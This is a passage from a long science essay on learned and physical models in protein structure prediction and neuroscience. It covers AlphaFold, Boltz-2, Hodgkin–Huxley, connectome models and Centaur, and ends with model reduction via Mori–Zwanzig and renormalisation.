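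Feldman and colleagues compared the model's prediction for each altered protein with its prediction for the unaltered one, so the test does not show what the altered proteins would really do. Many would probably not fold at all, which is hard to learn from an archive of folded proteins. The result was the same for proteins without a similar sequence in the training data. This is evidence against the model simply reproducing a close relative's structure, although these proteins may still share a fold with a protein in the archive.

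Fold-switching proteins provide a test with known answers. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, changes from helices to a sheet when it binds its partners. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds. They report a benchmark in which researchers used various AlphaFold methods to generate about 300,000 structures for 92 fold-switchers whose second structures were in the training data. The methods found the second structure in 35% of cases. When it was not in the training data, they found it in one case out of seven.

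Researchers disagree about why AlphaFold 2 sometimes succeeds in predicting a protein's alternative structure. Wayment-Steele and colleagues divided alignments into clusters of similar sequences and argued that AlphaFold 2 can predict a different structure from the co-evolution in each cluster. Lee and Porter think the second structure has to be in the training data. They tested the clusters on CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without alternative structures, and none of 1,200 predictions matched experiment. For proteins in general, CFold did predict 57% of alternative structures, mostly where the change was small or moderate. So the method can predict structures that were not in its training data, but it has not done so reliably when the whole pattern of contacts changes.

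### Trials on new structures

A model can be useful without having learned general physics. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested co-folding models on 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The structures were unpublished at the time, so the models could not have trained on them. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the correct position, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. A conventional docking program, which scores positions with a physics-inspired formula, placed 40%.

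AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on ligands unlike any in its training data as on familiar ones. The protein itself, Mac1, was familiar, because up to 326 of Kim and colleagues' earlier structures of it were public before the models' training cutoffs. AlphaFold 3 did poorly when the protein had to change shape. In 20 of the complexes, a loop moves by about 8 ångströms to open the site, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have learned specific patterns of interaction rather than deeper physics.

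Other prospective results favour using learned and physical methods together. Kim and colleagues cite earlier searches for drug-like molecules in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many good candidates as experimental structures did. But in their own analysis of three such searches, AlphaFold 3's confidence was worse than docking scores at separating molecules that bind from those that don't. Lu and Huang cite an analysis of 3,766 designed proteins tested in the laboratory. Physics-based measures helped identify the ones that bound their targets, even when a structure predictor's confidence was already known.

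### Predicting how often each shape occurs

A protein in solution moves between shapes. If two shapes differ in free energy by ΔG, the protein spends exp(ΔG/kT) times as long in the one with lower free energy as in the other. A network that has learned the right energies should produce the shapes in these proportions.

BioEmu, a diffusion model from Microsoft Research, aims to do this. Its developers trained it on predicted structures, experimental measurements of protein stability, and more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, about 25 times as much as in the Anton folding runs. BioEmu generates thousands of independent shapes an hour on one graphics processor, and its developers report free-energy errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the ratio between two shapes by a factor of about 5.4, so a true 50:50 split could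 be predicted as 84:16.

That is accurate enough to separate common shapes from very rare ones, but not to give exact proportions. BioEmu learned partly from force fields, so it can inherit their errors, as weather networks inherit errors from a reanalysis. Its samples are separate snapshots, so they do not show how a protein gets from one shape to another or how long that takes.

Most co-folding models learn largely from crystal structures, which need not reflect how often a protein takes each shape in solution. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) measured how often Boltz-2 generates each shape. Generating structures independently is too slow for this, because a shape with a probability of one in a million takes about a million tries to appear. Hasyim instead used *transition path sampling*, a method from molecular simulation. It slightly changes the random noise behind one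 structure, generates a new structure from it, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours rare shapes. Hasyim then corrected the counts for that preference.

Boltz-2 usually found the main structure but made the alternatives far too rare:

| Alternative shape | Share of Boltz-2's output | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chignolin (10 residues), unfolded | 0.0025% | About 45% of molecules |
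| Src, an enzyme, with its clamp released | 0.081% | About 25% in a related enzyme, from experiment and simulation |
| EF-Tu bound to GDP, open | 0.0009% | The form found in the crystal |

For chignolin, the free energy error is about 10 kT, or roughly 6 kilocalories per mole, which is as large as the total stability of many natural proteins.

Some results do suggest that Boltz-2 has learned more than its training structures. For EF-Tu with nothing bound to it, Hasyim found a half-open shape, between the closed and open forms, that matches nothing in the training data. This shape was an energy minimum in one force field, but a second did not clearly support it. In another complex, however, Boltz-2 never found the correct position for the ligand, and all its predictions were more similar to training examples than the true structure was. It also produced mirror images of parts of aurodox, an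 antibiotic with a single known form. The study covers one model and a few proteins, and some of its checks depend on approximate force fields.

### Which folding question has been answered

Jumper and colleagues claimed to address only "the structure prediction component" of the protein folding problem. Their method, AlphaFold 2, and its successors have largely answered the first of the three folding questions, what structure a sequence takes, for the main structure of natural proteins with enough known relatives. They are much less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, several folds or no fixed structure, and for heavily altered sequences. The other two questions, how a chain reaches its structure and which forces determine it, remain open. The order of AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures and its ranking of candidates are clues to both, but they are not a theory of folding.

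People who call the problem solved usually mean the first question. The full title of *Starting at Go* says that protein structure prediction "succumbs to machine learning", and CASP14 supports that description. Lee and Porter object that a protein's function depends on all the shapes it takes and how often it takes each one. Because every protein obeys the same physics, they see the failures on fold-switchers as a sign that the models have not learned general rules of folding. A biologist can now get the usual shape of a natural enzyme in minutes, but still can't rely on the predicted structure to tell whether a mutation will make that enzyme unfold.

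## Neurons and brains: detailed simulation, reduced models and trained networks

Protein chemists agree that they want to predict a protein's structure, but neuroscientists have many targets: the voltage across a cell's membrane, the rhythm of a small circuit, the responses of thousands of cells to a film, or a person's next choice. A model that predicts one of these well may be useless for another. The field's most admired model predicts membrane voltage.

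### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

The inside of a resting neuron is about 65 millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. When the neuron fires, this voltage shoots up past zero and returns within a few milliseconds, and the resulting spike travels along the cell's fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how this happens in the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold a wire. In modern notation, the main equation of Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, is

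C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current from an electrode or from neighbouring membrane. The other three terms are the flows of sodium, potassium and a mixture of other ions called the leak. Each flow depends on how easily the ions can cross and on how far V is from E, the voltage at which that flow would stop. E is well above zero for sodium and somewhat below the resting voltage for potassium, so sodium entering the cell raises V and potassium leaving it lowers V.

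The constants g_Na and g_K are the largest possible conductances. The variables m, h and n, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of each is available. All three follow the same kind of equation:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

One can picture particles that switch between a shut and an open position. Then n is the fraction that are open, α is the rate at which shut ones open, and β is the rate at which open ones shut. Both rates depend only on the voltage. Sterratt, in *The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential*, gives the fitted formulas for them, from which these values follow:

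| Variable | Role | Value at rest (−65 mV) | Value it approaches at 0 mV | Time constant at 0 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | Turns sodium on | 0.053 | 0.974 | 0.24 ms |
| h | Turns sodium off as it falls | 0.596 | 0.003 | 1.0 ms |
| n | Turns potassium on | 0.318 | 0.909 | 1.6 ms |

The spike results from the differences between the time constants. If something pushes the voltage up far enough, m responds almost at once and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further and increases m again. About a millisecond later h has fallen and n has risen, so sodium stops entering and potassium leaves.

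Hodgkin and Huxley found the rates with a *voltage clamp*, a feedback circuit that injects the current needed to hold V fixed. At a fixed voltage no current goes into charging the membrane, so the injected current equals the current carried by ions. They separated the sodium current from the potassium current by replacing much of the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, and comparing recordings made with normal and reduced sodium.

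After a step in voltage, the potassium conductance rises with a delay, but when the voltage steps back, the conductance falls without one. Raising a variable n that approaches its limit exponentially to the fourth power produces the delay, which n alone lacks. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted a little better, but Hodgkin and Huxley judged the gain too small to justify the complication. With the voltage held 38 mV above rest, the conductance levelled off at 10.29 millisiemens per square centimetre, out of an estimated maximum of 24.31, so n had reached the fourth root of 10.29/24.31, or 0.806. The curve that fitted best had a time constant of 2.6 milliseconds, which gives the rate constants α = 0.806/2.6 = 0.31 and β = 0.194/2.6 = 0.075 per millisecond. Hodgkin and Huxley repeated this at other voltages and drew a smooth formula through the results.

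Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to data that contained no spikes. They then let the voltage vary freely and solved the equations, which, according to Sterratt, took three weeks on a hand-operated calculator. The solution had a spike of nearly the right shape, height and duration. The equations also gave the spike's speed and the short period afterwards when the fibre is hard to excite. They worked without adjustment under an experimental condition very different from the one used for fitting, and few of the learned models in this field have passed such a demanding test.

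Hodgkin and Huxley began their experiments with the idea that a negatively charged carrier moves sodium across the membrane. A carrier slow enough to match the data should have produced a large outward current before the inward one. They saw no sign of it, so they dropped that version of the idea. They also inferred that about six charges had to move together, because the sodium conductance rose so steeply with voltage. If it depended on the position of a single charge, multiplying it by e (about 2.7) would take a voltage change of 25 mV, but in the experiments 4 mV was enough.

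Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had pictured. Equations of a very different form could probably have fitted the clamp data and predicted the spike equally well. They did consider it established that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by voltage, are enough to produce a spike. The proteins responsible, ion channels, were identified later. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that Hodgkin and Huxley never referred to them. The potassium channel turned out to have four subunits, which agrees with the fourth power in the equations, but Sterratt notes that its gates do not act independently, although the equations assume they do.

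### FitzHugh and Nagumo's two variables

Four coupled equations are hard to analyse without a computer. Neuronal Dynamics' *Dimensionality Reduction and Phase Plane Analysis* shows how to reduce them to two. First, m settles so quickly that one can replace it with the value it would reach at the present voltage. Second, h and n change at similar speeds in opposite directions, so a single *recovery variable* can represent both. In the table, the settled values of h and n add up to about 0.91 at rest and at 0 mV but only 0.79 at −30 mV, so combining them is an approximation.

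Richard FitzHugh went further in 1961 and kept only the general shape of the two equations. In 1962 Jin-ichi Nagumo and colleagues proposed an electrical circuit that obeys them. Izhikevich and FitzHugh (2006), in *FitzHugh-Nagumo model*, give them as

dV/dt = V − V³/3 − W + I

dW/dt = 0.08(V + 0.7 − 0.8W)

Here V is the voltage in arbitrary units and W is the recovery variable. With no input, the model rests at V = −1.20 and W = −0.62. Suppose W stays at that value while something pushes V up. V falls back to rest unless it passes −0.79, in which case it keeps rising without a further push until it reaches 1.99. This rise is the upstroke of a spike. W then increases, slowly because of the factor 0.08. Once W passes 2/3, V can no longer stay high and drops to about −2, which is below rest. Until W has fallen again, a push that would have caused a spike at rest does not cause one.

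The model therefore keeps the threshold, the spike, the undershoot and the recovery period, but it has no terms for sodium or potassium. To simulate a toxin that blocks half of a fibre's sodium channels, a researcher can halve g_Na in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, but FitzHugh's model has no corresponding parameter. FitzHugh's model is more useful for understanding why a steady current can make a neuron fire repeatedly, because it has only two equations and their behaviour can be plotted on a single graph.

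### One rhythm from many circuits

The squid axon was unusually well suited to modelling because Hodgkin and Huxley could measure each current separately in a single uniform piece of membrane. In a circuit of several neurons, researchers often know the overall activity much better than the individual conductances. A natural approach is to adjust the unknown conductances until the model behaves like the animal, then treat the fitted values as estimates of the real ones.

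Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed why this can go wrong. They studied the *pyloric rhythm*, which a small group of lobster neurons produces to drive part of the stomach. Three types of neuron fire in bursts, always in the same order. Prinz and colleagues represented each type by one model neuron with eight conductances and joined the three with seven inhibitory synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to almost enough to fix the receiving cell's voltage. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

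About four million of these circuits (20%) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of the cycle and the gaps between bursts. Of these circuits, 452,516 fell within the range of the real animals on all 15 measures. They included every possible combination of the model neurons, and most of the synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a typical rhythm and found a group of 633 within 10% of it on every measure. Even in that group, the strengths of most synapses covered the whole range.

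Requiring the circuits to produce the rhythm ruled out almost 98% of them. Of those that succeeded, only 0.1% had a synapse stronger than 3 nanosiemens from the second type of neuron to the third. This synapse is weak in real lobsters too. But a modeller could infer very little about the strength of the other synapses, even from a perfect match to the rhythm. The late snapshots of the cooling rod had a similar limitation.

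A grid of simulations cannot establish how much real animals vary. For this reason, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models was suited to the problem. Measurements have since supported the main point. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that conductances in many circuits, from invertebrates to mammals, can vary several-fold while the activity stays nearly identical. Circuits that look alike in normal conditions can behave very differently when disturbed. Extreme temperatures, for example, disrupt the pyloric circuit's rhythm in different ways in different animals.

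Disturbances are therefore one way to tell the candidates apart. They are also a warning about what a fitted model is good for, since two circuits with the same rhythm might respond differently to a drug. Modellers no longer need to try every combination. They can define a score and let an optimiser look for conductances that improve it, a method that *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes. This finds working circuits much faster, but a low error does not make one of them the animal's own. (Many complicated models have combinations of parameters that hardly affect the output, and this can help explain why short theories work.)

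### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, led by Henry Markram, tried to build a piece of brain from measured parts and let the overall behaviour emerge instead of fitting it. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a reconstruction of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, in the region that handles touch. It had about 31,000 neurons, joined by about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses. Each neuron had a branching shape and Hodgkin–Huxley-type channels over its surface.

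Most of this came from rules rather than direct measurement. The team had traced the shapes of about a thousand neurons, sorted them into 55 types, and filled the volume with copies and variants. Nobody had mapped the wiring of that piece of tissue, so the program found places where the branches of two neurons came close enough to touch, then removed candidate synapses until the numbers matched experimental counts. Researchers had recorded from connected pairs for only a small share of the possible combinations of cell types, so the team had to extrapolate the properties of the other connections from those recordings.

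Markram and colleagues reported that the simulation reproduced various laboratory results without being tuned to them. This is evidence that its rules are at least partly right, since the simulation could have failed to match those results. But given the lobster study, agreement on overall activity is weak evidence that the 37 million individual synapses are modelled correctly. The simulated tissue also had no natural input and no task, so nobody could check whether it processed touch the way a rat does.

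By then Markram's plans had caused an open dispute. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he had helped to found, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project's best-known aim was to simulate the human brain. In July 2014, after it had dropped cognitive neuroscience from its core, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management, and hundreds more added their names. Many of them thought too little was known about the brain for a simulation on that scale to mean much. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the project changed its leadership and shifted towards shared databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

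Computers have since removed much of the practical obstacle. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has about 9 million neurons, modelled with branches and channels, and 26 billion synapses. Researchers at Jülich in Germany are preparing to simulate much simpler neurons on the supercomputer JUPITER, and aim to match the number in the human cortex, around 20 billion. Both are achievements in computing. The mouse model has about 290 times as many neurons and 700 times as many synapses as the 2015 reconstruction, but its builders still had to take most connection strengths from averages and rules.

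### Models built on the fly's wiring

Researchers have produced a *connectome*, a map of every neuron and synapse, for the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. They sliced brains very thinly and photographed each slice with an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect and at how many places, but they don't directly show how strongly a synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds.

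In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues filled in those unknowns by training. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 64 cell types repeated across the eye. Cells of the same type share the same properties, so a network of tens of thousands of neurons had only 734 adjustable numbers. They used standard neural-network training methods to teach it to work out how things move in short films, without any recordings of neural activity. They then compared each cell type with published experiments, and the model agreed with 26 studies on several well-known properties, including which cells respond to light or dark and which respond to particular directions of motion.

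This works because three things constrain the model: the wiring, the rule that cells of the same type share properties, and the assumption that the circuit evolved to detect motion. These do not fully determine the model, so when Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions from different starting values, the versions did not all give the cells the same tuning. Versions that were better at the task tended to match the fly better. The method would have no task to train on if nobody knew the circuit's purpose.

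Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled almost the whole brain in the same year, using a simpler approach. Each neuron is a *leaky integrate-and-fire* unit. Its voltage drifts back towards rest, each incoming spike raises or lowers it, and when it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. All neurons have the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which was the only number the team adjusted. The connection is positive or negative depending on the sending neuron's predicted chemical messenger.

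They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which others fired. Activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it should. The model also predicted which neurons in between were needed, and the team mostly confirmed these predictions by activating or silencing those neurons in real flies. This is a remarkable result for a model with no ion channels and identical neurons. Feeding may be a favourable case, since the path from taste to movement is short. The model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out hunger and the many chemical signals that change how a fly's neurons respond.

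In a theoretical study published in 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used one artificial network as the "brain" and trained a second, with the same wiring but unknown cell properties, to imitate it. In networks with many feedback loops, the wiring often did little to determine the activity of neurons that the second network had not been trained to match. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove most of this ambiguity. The results suggest that a connectome does not solve the lobster problem by itself but can greatly reduce the number of recordings needed.

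### A learned model of the mouse visual cortex

Other researchers skip the wiring and train a network directly on recorded activity. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the animals watched films. (A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data so that others can adapt it to new tasks.)

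Their network has four parts. The first uses the position of the eye to work out what the mouse saw on the screen. The second estimates how alert the mouse was from its running speed and pupil size. The third, called the core, does most of the computation. It combines the outputs of the first two and extracts visual features that change over time. The fourth predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of 512 of these features at one place in the image.

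Wang and colleagues trained the core on 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the other three parts. A prediction's score was its correlation with the recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow. For the median score on new films to exceed 0.65 in every mouse, models trained from scratch on individual mice needed more than an hour of recordings from each, while models with the shared core needed less than half an hour.

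The more interesting tests used images unlike the training films, such as drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise. With 16 minutes of film from a new mouse, the model scored above 0.55 on drifting stripes, which were not in its training data. Wang and colleagues also used the model to estimate each neuron's preferred orientation, the angle of edge to which it responds most. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the estimate typically differed from the real neuron's preference by 4 degrees. The model extrapolated to new kinds of image, which suggests that it learned something about how these neurons respond rather than about films.

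The 512 weights also contained information about anatomy, although the network had no anatomical data. Wang and colleagues used the weights to predict which of 11 types a neuron belonged to, in a mouse whose brain tissue other researchers had mapped with an electron microscope. The predictions were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The weights improved the predictions even when the classifier was also given the neuron's depth. Depth could have accounted for part of the accuracy, because signals are noisier deeper in the brain and the types lie at different depths.

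Squaring the model's score of 0.65 gives 0.42, so it misses more than half of the variation that a perfect model could predict. The mice could walk on a treadmill, but their heads were fixed in front of a screen, and the model covers only part of the visual system. Its internal steps do not correspond to cells or synapses. It can predict how a neuron will respond to a new image, but not what would happen if half of the inhibitory neurons stopped working. The fly models can at least be used to study that question.

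It is also unclear whether the neurons need such a large network. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes much smaller two-layer models, fitted to the primary visual cortex of mice and monkeys, that predict most of the explainable variation in responses to still photographs. Their scores are not directly comparable with the larger network's, because responses to still images are easier to predict than responses to films, and the test included only the neurons that responded reliably, about half of those recorded. But a fairly compact description seems to exist at least for these neurons.

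### Centaur

Centaur predicts human behaviour and does not model neurons. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in July 2025. They started with Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, and collected 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as a text in which a participant reads the instructions, chooses, sees the result and chooses again. Then they added a small set of weights to the model and trained them to predict the choices.

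The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. On participants it had not trained on, Centaur scored 0.44. Psychologists' own models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the psychologists' models. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task or added another option.

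That is a substantial result for a single model, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Centaur makes its predictions the way people make their choices. Its input for each prediction includes what the person has done so far, and many people are consistent, so it could often predict well by continuing their earlier pattern. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole series of choices on its own and found that its behaviour differed systematically from human behaviour, even where its one-step predictions were good. Similarly, a weather model can predict the next six hours well but drift over ten days.

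The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could repeat as many as 256 digits, whereas people can usually repeat about seven. In another test, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to always pick one option. Centaur often kept choosing as participants had in the original task, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the text rather than on understanding what it had been asked to do. Its developers present it as a tool for finding better theories. A gap between its score and that of a psychologist's model can show that the theory is missing something, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

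### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Many neuroscientists hope that larger datasets will eventually make the brain understandable. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this hope on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles that engineers already understand completely. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped all the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a program could simulate every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

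Jonas and Kording first removed one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needs do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that the game happens to need while it starts. If they were part of a brain, one might mistakenly call them a "Donkey Kong area".

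Next they treated each switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although none of those examined directly set it. Average activity in different regions had rhythms like those recorded from brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A standard method for tracing influence between regions correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where results collect, but missed the influence in the other direction. Another method summarised all the activity with six signals. Some of these correctly matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but this reveals little about how the chip computes.

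Even with complete, noiseless data, the analyses therefore found real patterns but did not reveal the organisation that engineering students learn, in which instructions come in from memory, a decoder interprets them, and other circuits carry them out. Jonas and Kording do not conclude that such data are useless. The complete wiring map made a perfect simulation possible. But every transistor follows the same known rule, whereas neurons follow different rules, most of them unknown.

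An obvious objection is that brains differ from processors. Jonas and Kording themselves list many differences, such as the brain's noise, parallel operation and evolutionary origin. A general-purpose chip may also be an especially misleading case, because Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the program in memory rather than in any part of the chip. Brain areas are probably more specialised, so we may learn more about what an area does from damage to it. Jonas and Kording answer that nobody should assume the methods work better on brains, because brains and chips have enough in common, including parts that change their function from moment to moment.

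Another reply is that the experiments didn't isolate single operations. Starting up a game uses most of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording accept that their results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. Good experimenters try to isolate what they study, as Hodgkin and Huxley did when they held the voltage constant so that they could see one current at a time. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, also from 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues made the related argument that researchers should first analyse carefully what an animal is doing, because otherwise they won't know what to look for in its circuits. These replies limit the conclusion to broad recordings analysed without a good hypothesis, but that still covers a great deal of current work, including most of the data used to train learned models of the brain.

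### Disagreement about the target

Neuroscience has no common score for comparing its models. Weather services agree closely enough on what makes a good forecast to rank a simulation and a trained network on the same score, and protein researchers had CASP, although some of them now think it measured too little. In neuroscience, the squid equations predict a voltage, the lobster models predict a rhythm, the mouse network predicts a set of responses and Centaur predicts a choice, and doing better at one does not count as progress on the others. Neuroscience also lacks an agreed set of equations. Weather modellers can use the Navier–Stokes equations to work out what a finer grid would add, but nobody knows whether a model of thinking needs ion channels, only spikes, or neither.

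The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that neuroscientists can no longer avoid this choice. It says Hodgkin and Huxley's equations both predicted and explained the spike, whereas AI is now separating prediction from explanation. If a trained network leads to a way of suppressing seizures, the public may not mind that nobody understands it. The essay argues that understanding is valuable because it carries over to new problems, and cites a network that predicted simulated orbits well without learning the law of gravity.

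The evidence from neuroscience supports a narrower version of that case. The mouse network generalized to new kinds of image without a human-readable theory, but it has not been shown to generalize to a changed brain. Suppressing a seizure means passing a current through brain tissue or altering its ion channels, and a model's accuracy on films shown to healthy mice does not test whether it can predict the effects of those changes.

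## Why some systems have compact descriptions

A few variables are enough to describe a system if the others settle quickly, average out or have little effect on the result. Engineers have long predicted how a rod cools without tracking its atoms, for example, but neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model of the brain needs.

In the squid axon, the variable m relaxes so quickly that its value follows from the present voltage. *Prediction* (2010) estimates that an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules and notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the average of N independent quantities fluctuates only about 1/√N as much as a single one, or three parts in ten trillion here, so a thermometer gives a steady reading. In the simulations of small proteins, contacts absent from the native structure hardly affected the folding route.

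### Present, memory and noise

In the 1960s the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out how removing some of a system's variables changes its equations. The equation for each remaining variable has three terms: one that depends on the present values of the remaining variables, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a noise term that depends on the initial values of the removed variables.

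In *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, Chorin and Stinis explain the memory with billiard balls. Suppose a model follows only three of the balls on a table. The second ball hits the seventh, which later hits the third. The third ball's motion then depends on what the second was doing earlier, and a model without the seventh ball has to store that information in some other way.

A case with two variables shows when the memory matters. Suppose we keep x and discard y:

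dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = x − y/e

Here e is a positive constant that sets how long y takes to fade. Whatever x adds to y at one moment has shrunk by a factor of exp(−s/e) after a time s. Adding up these contributions gives y, and substituting the result into the first equation gives

dx/dt = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−s/e) x(t − s) ds + exp(−t/e) y(0)

The three terms are the present, the memory and the noise. The noise term isn't random, but someone who observes only x doesn't know y(0) and may have to treat the term as random. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (Wang, Benner and Heiland, 2026) derives the same formula for linear systems of any size.

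If e is 0.01, a past value of x loses 99% of its weight within 0.05 time units. x changes by only about 5% in that time, so we can replace x(t − s) with x(t). The weights add up to 0.01, which gives dx/dt = −0.99x, close to the exact long-run decay rate of 0.9899. The noise is also small, because starting y at 1 instead of 0 would add only about 0.01 to x.

If e is 1, the weights eventually add up to 1, and the same replacement gives dx/dt = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, this closure keeps x at 1, but the true value is 0.5 + 0.5 exp(−2t), which falls toward 0.5. The closure fails because it treats y as if x had already had time to build it up.

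| e | Exact x at time 1 | x at time 1 from dx/dt = −(1 − e)x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| 0.1 | 0.406 | 0.407 |
| 0.5 | 0.514 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.568 | 1 |

However, the case e = 1 does have a short description. Adding the two original equations shows that x + y never changes. If the total starts at 1, y is always 1 − x, so dx/dt = 1 − 2x exactly, with no memory. Lin and Lu (2019), in *Data-driven model reduction, Wiener projections, and the Koopman-Mori-Zwanzig formalism*, say that reduced variables typically show memory effects unless the system has special features such as separated scales or symmetries. Here the memory disappears because x + y is conserved, which a modeller has to notice to find the short description.

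A model may also need memory because it lacks a variable. Wang and colleagues apply their formula to a weight on a spring, keeping its position and discarding its velocity. The memory of past positions then never fades, but a model that also keeps the velocity needs no memory. *Stochastic Climate Theory* (2016) describes climate models that apply this principle by adding variables until the equations close. GraphCast's second input, the weather six hours earlier, may help in a similar way by showing how the weather is changing.

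### When modellers ignore the memory

The exact equation rarely saves any work, because computing the memory requires knowing how the discarded variables evolve. *Surrogate Trajectories Along Probability Flows* (2026) calls the calculation intractable in practice. Most modellers therefore assume the memory is very short. Chorin and Stinis accept this assumption where the discarded variables change much faster than the others. But they find it "astonishing" that people treat the assumption as obvious in general, decades after simulations showed long memory in a typical physical system.

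Chorin and Stinis give an example with two coupled oscillators. The model keeps one of them and averages over the possible states of the other at each moment. Its prediction is good at first, but it keeps oscillating forever while the true average dies away. The true average decays because the oscillator's starting state becomes less and less useful for predicting its current state. Chorin and Stinis think this casts serious doubt on similar averaging in large-eddy simulation, except in special cases.

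*Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) reports cases in which the memory term was very small but the model was inaccurate without it. To check whether a system suits the usual shortcut, modellers can use the numerical test in *A Computational Method to Extract Macroscopic Variables and Their Dynamics* (Froyland, Gottwald and Hammerlindl, 2013), which estimates how far apart the system's fast and slow time scales are and, if they are well separated, finds the slow variables.

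### Renormalisation

*Renormalisation* is a way to find which details matter at large scales. The method is to merge neighbouring variables or successive steps into one, rescale the result so that it has the same form as before, and repeat. Physicists call the numbers in the description irrelevant if they shrink with each repetition, and relevant if they grow or persist.

Two hypothetical kinds of particle hop along a line. At each step, the first kind moves by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 places with equal probability, and the second kind moves by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 places with equal probability. Both have a mean squared hop of 4. After one step they are easy to tell apart, because a particle two places from the start must be of the first kind. After 100 steps, the positions of both kinds follow almost the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20, and either kind has a 1.99% chance of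 being back where it started. Telling the two kinds apart by position would then take more than ten million particles.

Each time we merge two steps into one and rescale the distances, the curve's width stays the same and its excess kurtosis, a standard measure of departure from a bell shape, halves. A slight drift to one side would grow by a factor of 1.41 each time. This is why the diffusion equation describes so many kinds of particle with so few numbers.

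This example relies on a large gap between one hop and the distances observed. Magnets show that a short theory can exist without such a gap. In the Ising model, each site of a grid points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. At one critical temperature, aligned patches of every size appear, up to the size of the whole grid. Repeated merging still leaves only two relevant quantities, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field. The same large-scale statistics describe a liquid about to become indistinguishable from its vapour, although its molecules have little in common with magnets. Turbulence also has eddies of every size between its largest and smallest, yet Kolmogorov found a short law for their average energy.

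Merging can also change the parameters that remain. Chorin and Stinis averaged a travelling wave that has ripples behind its front. The averaged wave obeys a simpler equation with a different amount of friction. The less friction the original equation has, the more the averaged one has, because the ripples extend further and averaging smears out the front more.

### Sloppy models

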